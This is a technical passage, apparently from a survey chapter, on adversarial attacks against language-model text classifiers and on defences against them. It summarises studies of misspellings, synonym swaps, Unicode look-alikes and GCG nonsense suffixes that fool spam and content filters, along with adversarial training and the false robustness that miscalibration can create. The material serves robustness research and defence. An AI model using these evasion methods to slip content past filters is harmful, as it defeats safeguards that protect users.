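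This greedy procedure can settle on a poor first change. Fazla and colleagues instead used beam search, which develops several partly altered texts side by side. A genetic algorithm can also be used, which repeatedly mutates and recombines a population of altered texts. *Reevaluating Adversarial Examples in Natural Language* (Morris, Lifland and colleagues, 2020) compared a greedy and a genetic search under the same rules for acceptable synonyms. The greedy search made BERT misclassify 91.1% of film-review sentences and ran the classifier 77 times on average. The genetic search reached 95.0% but needed 3,226 runs. The greedy search is good enough for most purposes, though it slightly overstates worst-case accuracy.

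Targeting influential words can also narrow a search too much. In Chen and colleagues' experiment, lowest-strength typos aimed at influential words cut average accuracy to 71.7%, compared with 90.1% for untargeted typos. But the classifier labeled every targeted variant correctly for 66.3% of sentences, and every untargeted variant correctly for only 35.5%. Chen and colleagues suggest that the targeted program altered too few different words to find the rarer failures.

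An attacker's search method depends on their access to the classifier. An attacker with the network's parameters can compute gradients, which estimate the effect of many replacements at once. The ranking formula needs only the classifier's scores. Some attacks work with only the predicted label, and *LBA* (2026) describes one designed for few tries. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (2019) points out that a test of a spam filter against senders without direct access to the model should look very different from a test of worst-case performance. Developers have full access to their own classifiers, so they can also run the worst-case test.

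Searches over single characters work similarly. Abad Rocamora, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Revisiting Character-level Adversarial Attacks for Language Models*, ranked positions in the text instead of words. Their program fooled BERT on every film-review sentence that it had classified correctly, with an average of 1.5 edits. Llama 2-Chat, a seven-billion-parameter model from 2023, was far larger than BERT but hardly more robust. A faster version of the program fooled it on 95.5% of the film-review sentences that it had classified correctly, with an average of 2.6 edits.

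### Chosen misspellings and a word recogniser

*Combating Adversarial Misspellings with Robust Word Recognition* (Pruthi, Dhingra and Lipton, 2019) tested augmentation against misspellings chosen to defeat the classifier. The attack could swap two neighbouring letters, drop a letter, add one, or replace one with a neighbour on the keyboard. It could not change the first or last letter of a word, very common words, or words of fewer than four letters. Studies of reading suggest that people understand text with jumbled inner letters fairly easily. A human reader still found the original opinion in 48 of 50 attacked reviews that the classifier had got wrong, compared with 49 of 50 unaltered ones.

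The task was to classify sentences from film reviews as favourable or unfavourable. Besides BERT, Pruthi and colleagues tested an older kind of network, the BiLSTM, with words, characters or both as input. For one edit, the program tried every allowed edit until the label changed, so the results are exact worst-case accuracies for these edits. For two edits, it kept the most damaging first edit and then tried every second one, which can miss some pairs that would change the label.

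"Combating Adversarial Misspellings with Robust Word Recognition" compares four ways of defending BERT against misspellings. Two of them train BERT further. Data augmentation adds one randomly misspelt copy of each training example. Adversarial training adds misspelt examples that the current classifier gets wrong, retrains it, and repeats this until accuracy under attack stops improving. The other two defences correct the spelling before BERT receives the text, one using an existing spelling checker, After the Deadline, and the other using a word recogniser trained for the purpose.

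| BERT with | No edit | Swap | Drop | Add | Keyboard | Any one edit | Any two edits |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 90.3% | 64.1% | 59.2% | 46.2% | 54.3% | 45.8% | 24.6% |
| Data augmentation | 90.2% | 68.3% | 62.7% | 43.6% | 57.7% | 41.0% | 15.8% |
| Adversarial training | 89.6% | 69.2% | 63.6% | 50.0% | 60.1% | 47.0% | 20.2% |
| Spelling checker | 89.0% | 84.5% | 73.0% | 77.0% | 80.0% | 67.0% | 55.0% |
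| Word recogniser | 88.3% | 88.3% | 81.1% | 78.0% | 78.8% | 75.0% | 68.0% |

A single well-chosen letter swap lowered BERT's accuracy by 26 points. Data augmentation recovered four of those points and adversarial training recovered five. Augmentation left BERT slightly less accurate than before against added letters, and both methods did so against two edits of any kind. The retrained models had a low error on their training examples but failed on misspellings of words that had not been altered in training. Augmentation used only one altered copy per example, so a longer run with fresh copies might have done better. Even so, the gains were much smaller than those against random noise.

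The results for the older networks suggest that an unknown-word token can be an advantage. The BiLSTM with whole words as input classified 79.2% of unaltered sentences correctly, and 58.6% after the worst single edit. BERT's accuracy was 11 points higher on unaltered sentences but 13 points lower after the edit. When most misspellings share one token, an attacker has few different inputs to try. BERT's tokenizer turns misspellings into many different inputs, one of which may lead to the wrong label. The BiLSTM with characters as input had the lowest accuracy after the edit, falling from 70.3% to 32.6%.

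The word recogniser is a small separate network that predicts the correct spelling of each word from its first letter, its last letter, an unordered count of the letters between them, and the surrounding words. Swapping two inner letters changes none of these inputs for the word, which is why accuracy was 88.3% both with and without swaps. Dropping or adding a letter changes the count, so those edits still lowered accuracy somewhat. Pruthi and colleagues trained the recogniser to restore misspelt words, and they argue that it learns more about spelling this way than a classifier can learn from the labels of film reviews.

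They also had to decide what to do with words outside the recogniser's list of 10,000. It could pass them on unchanged, hand them to a second recogniser with a vocabulary of about 78,000 words, or replace them with a neutral word such as "a". The second recogniser made the fewest mistakes, but the neutral word gave the best protection. To explain this, Pruthi and colleagues defined a measure called sensitivity. Take a sentence $s$ and its misspelt variants $s'_1, \dots, s'_n$. Let $W$ be the recogniser and $V$ the step that converts its output into the classifier's input. Then

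$$\text{sensitivity} = \mathbb{E}_s\left[\frac{\text{number of different inputs among } V(W(s'_1)), \dots, V(W(s'_n))}{n}\right].$$

If 100 misspellings of a word lead to only 11 different inputs, the sensitivity is 11%. The table gives the results for BERT with all four kinds of edit.

| Treatment of unrecognised words | Words restored wrongly | Sensitivity | Accuracy after one chosen edit |
|---|---|---|---|
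| Pass on unchanged | 10.2% | 30.3% | 68.0% |
| Second recogniser | 6.9% | 14.7% | 73.0% |
| Replace with "a" | 10.6% | 11.3% | 75.0% |

The calculation with 2,576 variants shows why sensitivity matters. If a recogniser reduces them to 300 different inputs, and the classifier fails on each independently with a probability of 0.1%, then 74% of strings have no variant that fools the classifier, instead of 8%. This improvement comes entirely from giving the attacker fewer chances, since the classifier is unchanged.

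Replacing unfamiliar words can also remove useful information. On a second task, deciding whether two sentences mean the same thing, the recogniser that inserted "a" reduced accuracy on unaltered text from 89% to 84%, because it altered correctly spelt names. Leaving unrecognised words unchanged kept accuracy at 89%. With this approach, accuracy after two chosen edits was 81.5%, compared with 31% for BERT alone.

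The protection depended heavily on the restrictions. Abad Rocamora and colleagues later put the recogniser in front of BERT and allowed up to ten edits. With restrictions much like the original ones, their search still succeeded on 70.3% of the correctly classified sentences, compared with 96.7% without the recogniser. When they lifted the restrictions, it succeeded on every sentence, with an average of 1.3 edits. Allowing changes to first letters alone raised the success rate to 98.6%, and allowing characters other than lower-case English letters raised it to 99.2%. Spammers who write "V1agra" use more than lower-case letters, so the 2019 figures are a poor guide to how well a filter would work against them.

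### Replacing a single word

An attacker can also look for words that fool a classifier on many texts. Xu, Alnegheimish and colleagues (2024), in *Single Word Change is All You Need*, noticed that a classifier repeatedly labelled business news as technology news when they added the word "online". The study develops a method from Xu's 2023 thesis, *Towards Deployable Robust Text Classifiers*.

For each word $w$ in the classifier's vocabulary, they defined the flip capability $\kappa(w)$. Let $D^+$ be the set of training sentences that the classifier gets right. Then

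$$\kappa(w) = \frac{\text{number of sentences in } D^+ \text{ that } w \text{ can flip}}{\text{number of sentences in } D^+},$$

where $w$ can flip a sentence if putting it in place of some word there changes the predicted label. A second measure, $\rho$, is the share of all pairs of a sentence and a word for which no position works. It equals 1 minus the average of $\kappa$ over the vocabulary.

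Computing $\kappa$ exactly took 197 hours on a graphics processor for a BERT classifier of news topics and 115 hours for a BERT classifier of film reviews. The average word could flip about 9% of the news texts and 16% of the reviews. The top 0.1% of words, about 30, could flip as many as 39% of the news texts and 49% of the reviews. Failures therefore cluster on particular words as well as on particular texts. This helps attackers, because a word that worked on one message is a good first choice for the next.

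These figures include many changes that should alter the label. Replacing "riveting" with "dreadful" makes a favourable review unfavourable, and replacing it with almost any other word removes the main clue. The attack that Xu and colleagues built on $\kappa$ is more selective. It tries the 50 words with the highest estimated $\kappa$ at different positions and favours results that are fluent and close to the original. An attack counts as successful only if the original and altered sentences score above 0.8 on an automatic measure of similarity.

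The defence was to train the classifier further on sentences with replaced words. In half of each batch, a program used gradients to choose the replacement most likely to cause a mistake. The other half mixed original sentences, sentences with random replacements and sentences with words typical of other classes. The table compares attack success rates for this defence, purely random replacement and A2T, an earlier method of adversarial training. The rates are averages over four datasets of news, film reviews and hate speech.

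| Further training | BERT | DistilBERT |
|---|---|---|
| None | 87.6% | 85.6% |
| Random replacements | 79.4% | 85.1% |
| A2T | 72.2% | 80.9% |
| Mixture with gradient-chosen replacements | 57.2% | 64.5% |

Xu and colleagues report the improvement as 30.4 and 21.2 percentage points, with little loss of clean accuracy. The mixture also lowered the success rates of three other attack programs in 20 of 24 comparisons, so its protection extended beyond the attack it was designed for. But that attack still succeeded on more than half of the correctly classified texts. The gains were also uneven. On news, the success rate against BERT fell from 82.7% to 33.7%, while on one set of film reviews the rate against DistilBERT stayed at about 73%.

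Random replacement improved average robustness much more than worst-case robustness. On the film reviews, it raised BERT's $\rho$ on training sentences from 86.4% to 98.2%, so the average word could flip fewer than 2% of sentences, but the attack success rate fell only from 93.5% to 84.2%. The gradient-based mixture raised $\rho$ to 99.8% on training sentences but only from 77.2% to 83.1% on test sentences, so much of what BERT had learned evidently applied only to the sentences it had trained on.

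### When the altered text has a different correct label

All these success rates assume that the altered text still deserves its original label. Search programs can break this assumption, because the easiest way to change a classifier's answer is often to change the meaning. TextFooler, a widely used program that swaps words for supposed synonyms, turned "a riveting and surprisingly romantic ride" into "a baffling and surprisingly sappy motorbike". BERT then classified the review as unfavourable, which is arguably the correct label for the altered text.

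Morris and colleagues proposed four conditions that a successful variant may have to meet, depending on the purpose. It should keep the meaning, introduce no grammatical errors, stay close to the original in spelling, and not look altered. They asked people to rate whether the changes made by two programs preserved the meaning, from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). TextFooler's changes averaged 3.28 and those of a genetic search averaged 2.70, both below 4 ("agree").

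Morris and colleagues then made TextFooler's rules stricter. It had to choose replacements with much more similar word vectors, keep the vector of the whole sentence almost unchanged, and pass a grammar check. People now rated how well the variants preserved meaning at about 4 on average, but the attack success rate on five collections fell from 85–95% to 5–15%. They conclude that models are fairly robust to synonym replacements that preserve meaning. But the strict rules probably also reject many harmless variants, so these low rates are not a reliable estimate of the worst case either.

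More recent studies with human readers confirm the problem, but their estimates of its size differ. The largest, *How do humans perceive adversarial text?* (Dyrmishi, Ghamizi and Cordy, 2023), had 378 participants and covered nine word-replacement programs. Participants gave 71.9% of the altered reviews their original label, compared with 88.8% of the unaltered reviews, so some of the mismatches on altered reviews reflect ordinary disagreement about what a review means.

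| Study | Alterations | Share that passed the human check |
|---|---|---|
| Pruthi and colleagues | Misspelt inner letters | 96% kept the opinion |
| Dyrmishi and colleagues | Nine word-replacement programs | 55% to 88% kept the label |
| Xu and colleagues | Three word-replacement programs | 69% to 93% kept the label |
| Chen and colleagues | Typos, synonyms, words that fit the context | 20% to 32% were valid |
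| Fazla and colleagues | Beam search on factual claims | 7% kept the meaning |

Some of the spread arises because the questions differ. A review can lose part of its meaning and remain favourable, but changing one name or number in a factual claim makes it a different claim. Fazla and colleagues reported a success rate above 99% before the human check. Judges then found that 63% of the sampled texts had changed their meaning and 30% were nonsense. Nearly all of that sample came from attacks on a model with adversarial training, which may have forced the program to make larger changes. The program's automatic measure of meaning had nevertheless given such texts an average of 0.84 out of 1.

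Studies disagree even about the same program, so any single figure for how often people give altered texts their original label deserves caution. In the study by Dyrmishi and colleagues, participants gave the original label to 55% of the texts altered by CLARE, which uses a language model to suggest words, and to 86% of those altered by TextFooler. Xu and colleagues found 83% for CLARE and 69% for TextFooler on film reviews.

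Language models may write better variants and help check them. *Generating Valid and Natural Adversarial Examples with Large Language Models* found in 2023 that people and GPT-4 preferred variants written by a language model to TextFooler's. For *LBA*, GPT-4o judged that between 61% and 66% of the film reviews altered by five attack programs had kept their meaning.

Participants in Dyrmishi's study suspected that a computer had altered 60% of the attacked texts, compared with 21% of the originals. Such suspicion would make a phishing email less effective, since it has to look genuine, but matters less for an insult, which can still hurt when its wording is odd.

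A classifier may still be vulnerable on a text when the search returns an invalid variant. Suppose a search succeeds on 360 of 400 correctly classified texts, and readers find that 72% of the successful variants keep the original label. Then at least 259 texts, or 65%, have a valid variant that fools the classifier. For the other 101 successes, the search stopped at an invalid variant, but a valid one may exist. The search may also have missed valid variants of the 40 texts on which it failed, so the true rate could be anywhere from 65% to 100%.

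Training on these variants can also make a classifier less accurate. When Morris and colleagues added 7,382 of TextFooler's variants, with their original labels, to a training set of film reviews, BERT's accuracy on unmodified reviews fell slightly. Adding 825 variants from the stricter program did not lower it. When they attacked the retrained models, they found that neither set of variants had significantly changed robustness.

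## Training on variants that the classifier gets wrong

The success of adversarial training depends heavily on the search for failing variants, and searching through text is slow.

### The worst case as a training target

Adversarial training replaces the average over perturbations in the augmentation objective with a maximum over the allowed variants:

$$\min_\theta \; \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \max_{x' \in B(x_i)} \ell(f_\theta(x'), y_i).$$

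In the one-word spam filter before augmentation, the loss (minus the logarithm of the correct label's probability) is 0.31 on "free" and 2.13 on "fr3e". If a random generator produces "fr3e" once in a thousand draws, the average loss is still about 0.31, so correcting the mistake would barely lower the average. The maximum loss over the allowed variants is 2.13. If training brings it below $\log 2$, or 0.69, the correct label has a probability above one half for every allowed variant, and the string counts towards worst-case accuracy.

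Training alternates between searching for the highest-loss variant of each string in a batch and updating the network on those variants as if they were ordinary examples. Danskin's theorem justifies this when a single variant has the highest loss. If several are tied, an update that lowers the loss on one can raise it on another, and the highest loss may increase. Latorre and colleagues raised this objection in 2023 and proposed a correction that combines several high-loss variants.

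Finding a variant that the classifier gets wrong takes fairly little computation for images. Pixel values vary continuously, so the gradient shows how to change all of them slightly to raise the loss, and a few such steps usually find one. Text has no character halfway between "e" and "3", so a gradient can only estimate the effect of swapping them, and the program has to run the classifier to check. The greedy word-replacement search that Morris and colleagues tested ran BERT 77 times per sentence on average. A training step takes about as much computation as running the classifier three times, so a search before every step would multiply the computation for training by roughly 27. The searches also get longer as the classifier improves, because they stop only when they find a mistake.

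### Cheaper substitutes for the search

The simplest way to reduce computation is to search for variants only once. A developer trains a classifier in the ordinary way, finds variants of its training examples that it gets wrong, adds them to the training set with their original labels and trains again. Raina, Tan and colleagues (2024), in *Extreme Miscalibration and the Illusion of Adversarial Robustness*, call this the most common form of adversarial training for text. Because the search targeted the old classifier, the retrained one may handle every added variant correctly but make new mistakes on others.

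Repeating the search for misclassified variants after each round of training deals with this problem but takes more computation. It may still improve robustness only slightly, as Pruthi and colleagues found with misspellings.

Other methods leave the string alone and shift the token vectors, which do vary continuously. Projected gradient descent (PGD) works as follows.

1. Add a small random shift to the vectors of the input.
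2. Compute the gradient of the loss with respect to the shift, and move the shift a short way in the direction that raises the loss.
3. If the shift is now longer than a fixed limit, shorten it to that limit.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 several times, then update the network on the shifted vectors.

FreeLB, a variation on PGD, updates the network with the gradients from all the intermediate shifts, not just the last. In both methods, the shifted vectors usually match no token in the vocabulary, so the network is trained on inputs that no string can produce. ASCC keeps each word's vector within the region spanned by the vectors of its synonyms. These shifts are closer to the changes an attacker can make by replacing words, but the method requires a list of synonyms in advance.

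Raina and colleagues compared these methods on DeBERTa, a relative of BERT, using sentences from film reviews. They ran four attack programs against each trained model. DeepWordBug changes characters, and the other three replace words. The fixed set consisted of variants that DeepWordBug generated.

| Training | Clean | DeepWordBug | TextFooler | PWWS | BAE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 89.0% | 20.1% | 17.8% | 20.4% | 31.4% |
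| Fixed set of failing variants | 87.1% | 37.4% | 22.4% | 26.1% | 34.7% |
| PGD | 88.2% | 26.1% | 19.9% | 26.7% | 33.7% |
| FreeLB | 88.7% | 24.5% | 19.5% | 24.6% | 32.5% |
| ASCC | 87.8% | 26.8% | 15.1% | 23.5% | 33.6% |

Training on the fixed set raised accuracy by 17 points against the attack that had produced it and by three to six points against the others. On a second task, sorting Twitter messages by emotion, it raised accuracy under DeepWordBug from 8% to 29% but slightly reduced accuracy under TextFooler and PWWS. Vulnerability detectors had similarly gone unprotected when the code transformations used in training differed from those used in testing. Shifting the vectors helped less against DeepWordBug, but the models trained that way had not been trained on DeepWordBug's variants. On the film reviews, every model still misclassified more than half of the sentences it had originally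 classified correctly, whichever of the four attacks was used.

Vector shifts look even less favourable in a larger comparison. Wang and Lin (2025), in *Tougher Text, Smarter Models*, tested eight defences on BERT, RoBERTa and DeBERTa, using the full test sets of four datasets. The table shows DeBERTa's accuracy on film reviews and RoBERTa's training time relative to ordinary training on three tasks.

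| Defence | Clean | After TextFooler | After TextBugger | Training time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 90.7% | 9.9% | 34.2% | 1 |
| PGD | 89.2% | 5.4% | 30.1% | 4.1 to 10.2 |
| FreeLB | 91.2% | 8.6% | 34.8% | 2.2 to 3.1 |
| TAVAT | 90.9% | 10.6% | 38.4% | 2.6 to 4.2 |
| Label smoothing | 90.6% | 17.5% | 45.3% | 1.1 |
| High temperature | 90.3% | 47.8% | 56.8% | 1.0 to 1.1 |
| Varying high temperature | 90.2% | 49.4% | 57.2% | 1.1 |

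Label smoothing trains the classifier towards less extreme probabilities, such as 0.9 instead of 1. TAVAT, like PGD and FreeLB, shifts vectors. Averaged over the 12 combinations of model and collection, PGD raised accuracy after TextFooler by 1.4 points, FreeLB by 1.8 and TAVAT by 3.4. The high-temperature method, which performs no search during training, raised it by 31 points with almost no extra computation. That figure probably overstates the gain in robustness.

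### Robustness that disappears when the scores are rescaled

A classifier computes a raw score $l_c$ for each label $c$ and converts the scores into probabilities. The conversion can include a constant $T$, the temperature:

$$p_c = \frac{e^{l_c/T}}{\sum_j e^{l_j/T}}.$$

Changing $T$ after training never changes which label comes first, so it cannot correct or cause mistakes, but it can hide information that an attack program needs. Suppose there are two labels and the correct one leads by 5. At $T=1$ its probability is 0.993. If a misspelling cuts the lead to 4, the probability falls to 0.982, and the program keeps that misspelling and builds on it. At $T=0.1$ the leads become 50 and 40. Both probabilities round to exactly 1 in ordinary computer arithmetic, so the program cannot detect which edit brought the classifier closer to a mistake. A very high $T$ causes a similar problem by pushing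 every probability towards one half.

Raina and colleagues call the result an illusion of robustness. To expose it, they let the attacker rescale the classifier's scores. The attacker chooses the temperature that best fits the probabilities to labelled examples, searches for variants using the rescaled scores, and submits them to the original classifier. The table shows accuracy on film reviews before and after the attacker adds this rescaling. Some of the models use gradient normalisation, which gives every training update the same length.

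| DeBERTa model | TextFooler, as served | TextFooler, rescaled | DeepWordBug, as served | DeepWordBug, rescaled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, confidence raised after training | 54.4% | 17.8% | 65.6% | 21.6% |
| Ordinary, with gradient normalisation | 47.2% | 18.8% | 59.1% | 21.1% |
| PGD, with gradient normalisation | 58.0% | 17.7% | 67.0% | 25.7% |
| ASCC, with gradient normalisation | 54.3% | 15.1% | 67.4% | 26.8% |
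| Latorre's correction | 56.5% | 18.4% | 66.7% | 22.9% |

The model in the first row is the clearest example. It gives every string the same label as the ordinary model, which scored 17.8% under TextFooler, yet it appeared three times as robust. Developers can also create this illusion of robustness by accident. The correction that Latorre and colleagues proposed includes gradient normalisation, and when Raina's team removed that step, the extreme confidence disappeared. Presumably, the gradient would otherwise become very small once the model classifies the examples correctly, but normalisation keeps the updates at full length, so they continue to push the probabilities towards 1 long afterwards.

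Rescaling is easy to add to a test, but it isn't always enough. For a model whose confidence had been lowered to almost exactly 50%, fitting the temperature to labelled examples left accuracy after the PWWS attack at 27.6%. Searching directly for the temperature that made the attack most successful lowered accuracy to 20.9%, close to the ordinary model's 20.4%. The search is slower and needs many more queries, and a company running a filter might notice them.

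The same team also proposed training at a high temperature. Dividing the raw scores by 200 during training brings the probabilities closer together, so the network has to push the raw scores much further apart to reduce its loss. They reasoned that larger gaps would be harder for an attacker to close. On film reviews, accuracy rose from 18.8% to 26.8% after TextFooler and from 21.1% to 35.2% after DeepWordBug, while clean accuracy fell by one point. These figures are after rescaling, so the gains are real, but they vary by task. On the emotion task they were mostly below one point. On the news collection AG News, a high temperature lowered accuracy after TextFooler from 29.5% to 23.5%, though it helped when the training set was about a tenth of the size.

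A network trained this way becomes extremely confident when it returns to the normal temperature, and that confidence misleads attack programs. Raina's team found that the network's accuracy under attack looked about twice as high without rescaling as with it. The test procedure in Wang and Lin's benchmark does not include rescaling. Both teams trained models at a temperature of 10 on the same collection of film reviews, so the gains they reported against TextFooler, in points, can be compared.

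| Model | Raina and colleagues, rescaled | Wang and Lin |
|---|---|---|
| BERT | 4.9 | 31.3 |
| RoBERTa | 5.0 | 35.7 |
| DeBERTa | 4.4 | 37.9 |

The training settings differ, so the comparison is rough, but most of the benchmark's 31-point average gain is probably not real. The varying temperature, Wang and Lin's own addition, equals 10 plus half the entropy of the prediction, which measures the model's uncertainty. With two labels, the entropy is at most 0.69, so the temperature only varies between 10 and about 10.35. It is also hard to see why such a small change should have improved accuracy after TextFooler in all 12 comparisons.

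### A fast search for character edits

Searching real strings during training is still possible if the search is simple enough. Abad Rocamora, Schlarmann and colleagues (2025), in *Robustness in Both Domains*, designed one for CLIP, a model that turns images and captions into vectors so that a picture and its description end up close together. Image generators and content filters use CLIP's text encoder, the part that processes captions. Its developers can replace the encoder with a more robust version only if the vectors for ordinary text stay nearly the same. The training objective therefore uses the original encoder's output as the target:

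$$\min_\theta \sum_i \max_{x' \in B(x_i)} \big\| f_{\text{orig}}(x_i) - f_\theta(x') \big\|^2 .$$

This is a consistency loss with the worst variant in place of a random one. For each caption, the search has two steps.

1. Choose 50 random positions, try a space in each of them, and keep the position where the space moves the vector furthest from its target.
2. Try 50 random characters in that position and keep the worst.

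Every caption needs the same number of trials, so the program can search a whole batch at once. Attacking 128 sentences took 3.2 seconds, compared with 118 seconds for Charmer, a more thorough character search that Abad Rocamora's team published in 2024, and 15 seconds for a faster version of Charmer. Training on the program's variants gave almost as much protection as training on Charmer's. After one pass through the training data, a small CLIP model correctly classified 59.8% of news texts altered by the worst single-character edit that Charmer could find, compared with 60.2% when Charmer had also chosen the training variants.

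The full training run used 80,000 captions and allowed one edit per caption. Accuracy on news topics after one chosen edit rose from 44.5% to 63.2%, while accuracy on unedited text fell from 78.7% to 78.0%. The protection therefore carried over to news, although the encoder had trained only on captions. The retrained encoder also did better than the original at every number of edits up to five. The original's accuracy was close to zero with four or more edits.

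This study also measured how much the search itself contributes. With one trial per step, the program makes a random edit, so training becomes a form of ordinary augmentation. This added 9.9 points to accuracy after a chosen edit, compared with 18.7 points for fifty trials. Training on randomly edited copies thus gave a little over half the benefit. That is a better result than Pruthi and colleagues had with BERT, perhaps because the encoder trained for 30 passes over a large set of captions.

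The choice of allowed variants also mattered. Abad Rocamora and colleagues barred training edits that created a new English word, since changing one letter can turn a caption into a description of a different object. Without this rule, accuracy at recognising the objects in photographs fell from 74.7% to 65.5%, which suggests that the encoder learned to give different captions similar vectors. With the rule, the final model scored 72.6%. The researchers did not test word replacements, or attacks that alter an image and its caption together.

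### People as the search program

Automatic searches need a rule for changing a text without changing its correct label. For some tasks no such rule exists, and people have to find the failures. *Adversarial training for high-stakes reliability* (Ziegler, Nix and colleagues, 2022), from the research organisation Redwood Research, describes an early attempt at this. A language model continued short stories by one sentence, and a classifier, a DeBERTa model with 304 million parameters, had to block any continuation in which a character was injured. The researchers treated one missed injury as a stand-in for a catastrophic failure, so they cared far more about the worst case than the average.

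They started with 166,210 labelled story excerpts, 10% of them with injuries, and added failures in three rounds.

| Round | How people or programs made the examples | Training examples | Labelled injurious |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Contractors wrote stories that the classifier rated below 5% | 1,492 | 46% |
| 2 | GPT-3 paraphrased the first set, and a program kept paraphrases that the classifier accepted | 12,514 | 21% |
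| 3 | Contractors rewrote stories with the help of a tool | 4,904 | 62% |

The tool highlighted the words with the largest gradients. When a contractor clicked on a word, the tool listed plausible replacements, starting with those that lowered the classifier's score most. This resembles the greedy search used by an attack program, except that a person decides whether the result still describes an injury.

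Other contractors then labelled every example. The first group had meant all of their stories to contain injuries, but the labellers found injuries in fewer than half. If a program had copied the intended label to the paraphrases, most of them would probably have been mislabelled.

To measure the effect, Ziegler and colleagues timed contractors as they looked for new failures.

| Classifier | With the tool | Without the tool |
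|---|---|---|
| Before the three rounds | 13 minutes | 20 minutes |
| After the three rounds | 26 minutes | 44 minutes |

The time roughly doubled, though the last figure is uncertain (95% confidence interval: 31 to 67 minutes). The remaining failures also seemed milder. The worst of ten examples that fooled the first classifier mentioned a character's missing hand, while the worst of ten that fooled the last one only implied that someone's father had died earlier. But a single researcher made these ratings, and team members found more blatant failures when they attacked the final classifier themselves. Stories that fooled the final classifier fooled the earlier ones nearly as often, so most of the failures were present from the start.

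None of this was visible on ordinary stories. In a test set of 100,033 excerpts with 2,447 injuries, every version of the classifier missed only two or three injuries. The developers achieved this by setting the threshold for blocking at about 0.2%, which also blocked a quarter of the harmless continuations. The story generator could replace a blocked continuation with a new one, so the quality of the stories did not noticeably suffer, but a spam filter cannot replace a legitimate email that it blocks.

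### Rounds of attack and training on larger models

Larger models and automatic attacks have since given much bigger improvements. Howe, McKenzie and colleagues (*Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness*, 2025) trained classifiers from two families of language models. The Pythia classifiers had between 7.6 million and 11.6 billion parameters, and the adversarially trained Qwen2.5 classifiers had between 0.5 and 7 billion. The six tasks were spotting spam, judging film reviews, choosing the more helpful of two chatbot conversations, choosing the less harmful of two, checking whether two passwords match, and identifying the longer of two words.

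The attacks added a short string of nonsense to the input. For example, a legitimate email about a failed download ended with words such as "honesty debtors rheumatoid stick". The researchers read a sample and confirmed that the correct label stayed the same. The main attack, GCG, starts with ten arbitrary tokens. At each step it uses gradients to list promising replacements for single tokens, tries 128 of them and keeps the best. Adding a string this way gives the attacker far more freedom than a typo does, but the added text is much easier to notice.

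Increasing model size alone did not reliably protect against attack. On film reviews, the attack succeeded almost every time against the smallest Pythia model but less than 20% of the time against the largest. On spam, a model with 6.7 billion parameters did worse than one with 124 million, and on the word-length task size made no difference.

Adversarial training then proceeded in rounds.

1. Attack part of the training set and add 200 attacked examples to a pool.
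2. Assemble 1,000 training examples. Up to 800 come from the pool, and the rest are unaltered.
3. Train on them, save the model and begin the next round.

The first round used 200 attacked and 800 unaltered examples, and rounds from the fourth on used 800 attacked and 200 unaltered. Once the pool held more than 800 examples, the program favoured recent ones and those with a high loss. It also raised the number of GCG steps from 8 in early rounds to 64 in the last, because attacks with a fixed number of steps soon stopped succeeding.

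After five rounds, the attack success rate on several tasks had fallen from above 90% to below 20%, even though the test attack ran for 128 steps, twice the maximum in training. Further rounds brought the success rate below 5% for models of all sizes. Accuracy on unaltered text usually stayed the same or improved. Larger models needed fewer rounds to reach a given level of robustness, but more computing overall because each round required more.

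These gains are much larger than those Pruthi and colleagues got with misspellings. One reason may be that nonsense at the end of a message is easy to recognise as a category, so a network can learn to ignore it. A misspelling, by contrast, damages a word that the classifier needs.

The transfer tests fit this explanation. Howe and colleagues trained the models on GCG's strings at the end of the input, then changed the attack for testing. The training also made BEAST, a weaker program that builds its string one token at a time, less successful against models of every size. When GCG placed its string 90% of the way through the text, large Pythia models kept most of their protection on the spam task, while small ones improved more slowly or stopped improving. When the string came at the beginning, no model was reliably protected, though this test used only one training run. Position may also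 matter because these models process text from left to right, so a string at the beginning can affect how they process every later word.

Training on random strings was much less effective than training on strings found by search. It lowered GCG's success rate against small models from above 95% to below 75%, and helped large models less.

### The cost of attack and defence

Even after adversarial training, more computing gave the attacker more successes. Let $\rho$ be the attack success rate and $\kappa$ the computing spent on the attack. Howe and colleagues fitted the relationship with

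$$\frac{\rho}{1-\rho} = 10^{b}\,\kappa^{a},$$

where $a$ and $b$ depend on the model and the task. If $a$ is 1, doubling the computing raises a success rate of 2% to 3.9%. The curve has no point at which the attacker's efforts stop paying, so a success rate below 5% holds only for an attack of a given strength.

They next asked how much computing an attacker needs for a success rate of 2%, and how this grows with the defender's spending on adversarial training. On a graph with logarithmic scales, the results for each model lie roughly on a line with slope $s$, which means

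$$\text{attack cost} \propto (\text{training cost})^{s}.$$

For every model size they studied, $s$ was below 1. If $s$ were 0.5, a defender who used four times as much compute for training would only double the compute the attacker needs. At a fixed model size, the attacker can therefore keep up while increasing compute more slowly than the defender. The slopes were even worse for the defender when the attack differed from the one used in training.

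However, the slope compares rates of growth, not total amounts. The defender trains the model once, while this calculation counts the attack on a single input. A spammer who wants to disguise a million messages has to run the attack a million times, unless one string works on many of them.

For any given amount of training compute, larger models also took more compute to attack. Howe and colleagues suggest that if this trend holds beyond the sizes they tested, a large enough model could eventually take more compute to attack than to defend. A better attack could prevent this, and a way to find training variants with less compute could bring it closer. They name shifting a network's internal vectors as one candidate, since it takes less compute than GCG, although it did little for the smaller classifiers in the 2025 benchmark.

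## Standardising inputs and proving limits on their effect

Data augmentation and adversarial training try to teach a classifier $f$ to give a variant the same label as the original. A developer can instead remove the variation before the string reaches $f$. A program $N$ converts each string $x$ to a standard form, and $f$ classifies $N(x)$. If $N(x') = N(x)$, the two strings get the same label whatever $f$ has learned, so an attacker gains nothing by sending $x'$ instead of $x$. The drawback is that $f$ cannot distinguish the two strings even when their correct labels differ.

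### Standard characters and corrected spelling

Unicode defines several standard forms for text. NFC, a mild one, turns an "e" followed by an accent into the single character "é". NFKC, a stronger one, also replaces circled, double-struck and full-width letters with plain ones, and non-breaking spaces with ordinary ones. The model with XGLM's tokenizer lost little accuracy on decorative letters in Altıntaş and colleagues' tests because of a conversion of this kind. But NFKC also turns "2⁵" into "25", which would matter to a classifier that checks arithmetic.

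Neither form replaces a Cyrillic "о" with a Latin "o", because Unicode treats them as different letters, and neither removes zero-width spaces. A developer can add a table of look-alikes and a rule that deletes invisible characters. However, the table would put Latin letters into Russian words, and the rule would damage ordinary Persian spelling, which uses an invisible character to separate parts of a word.

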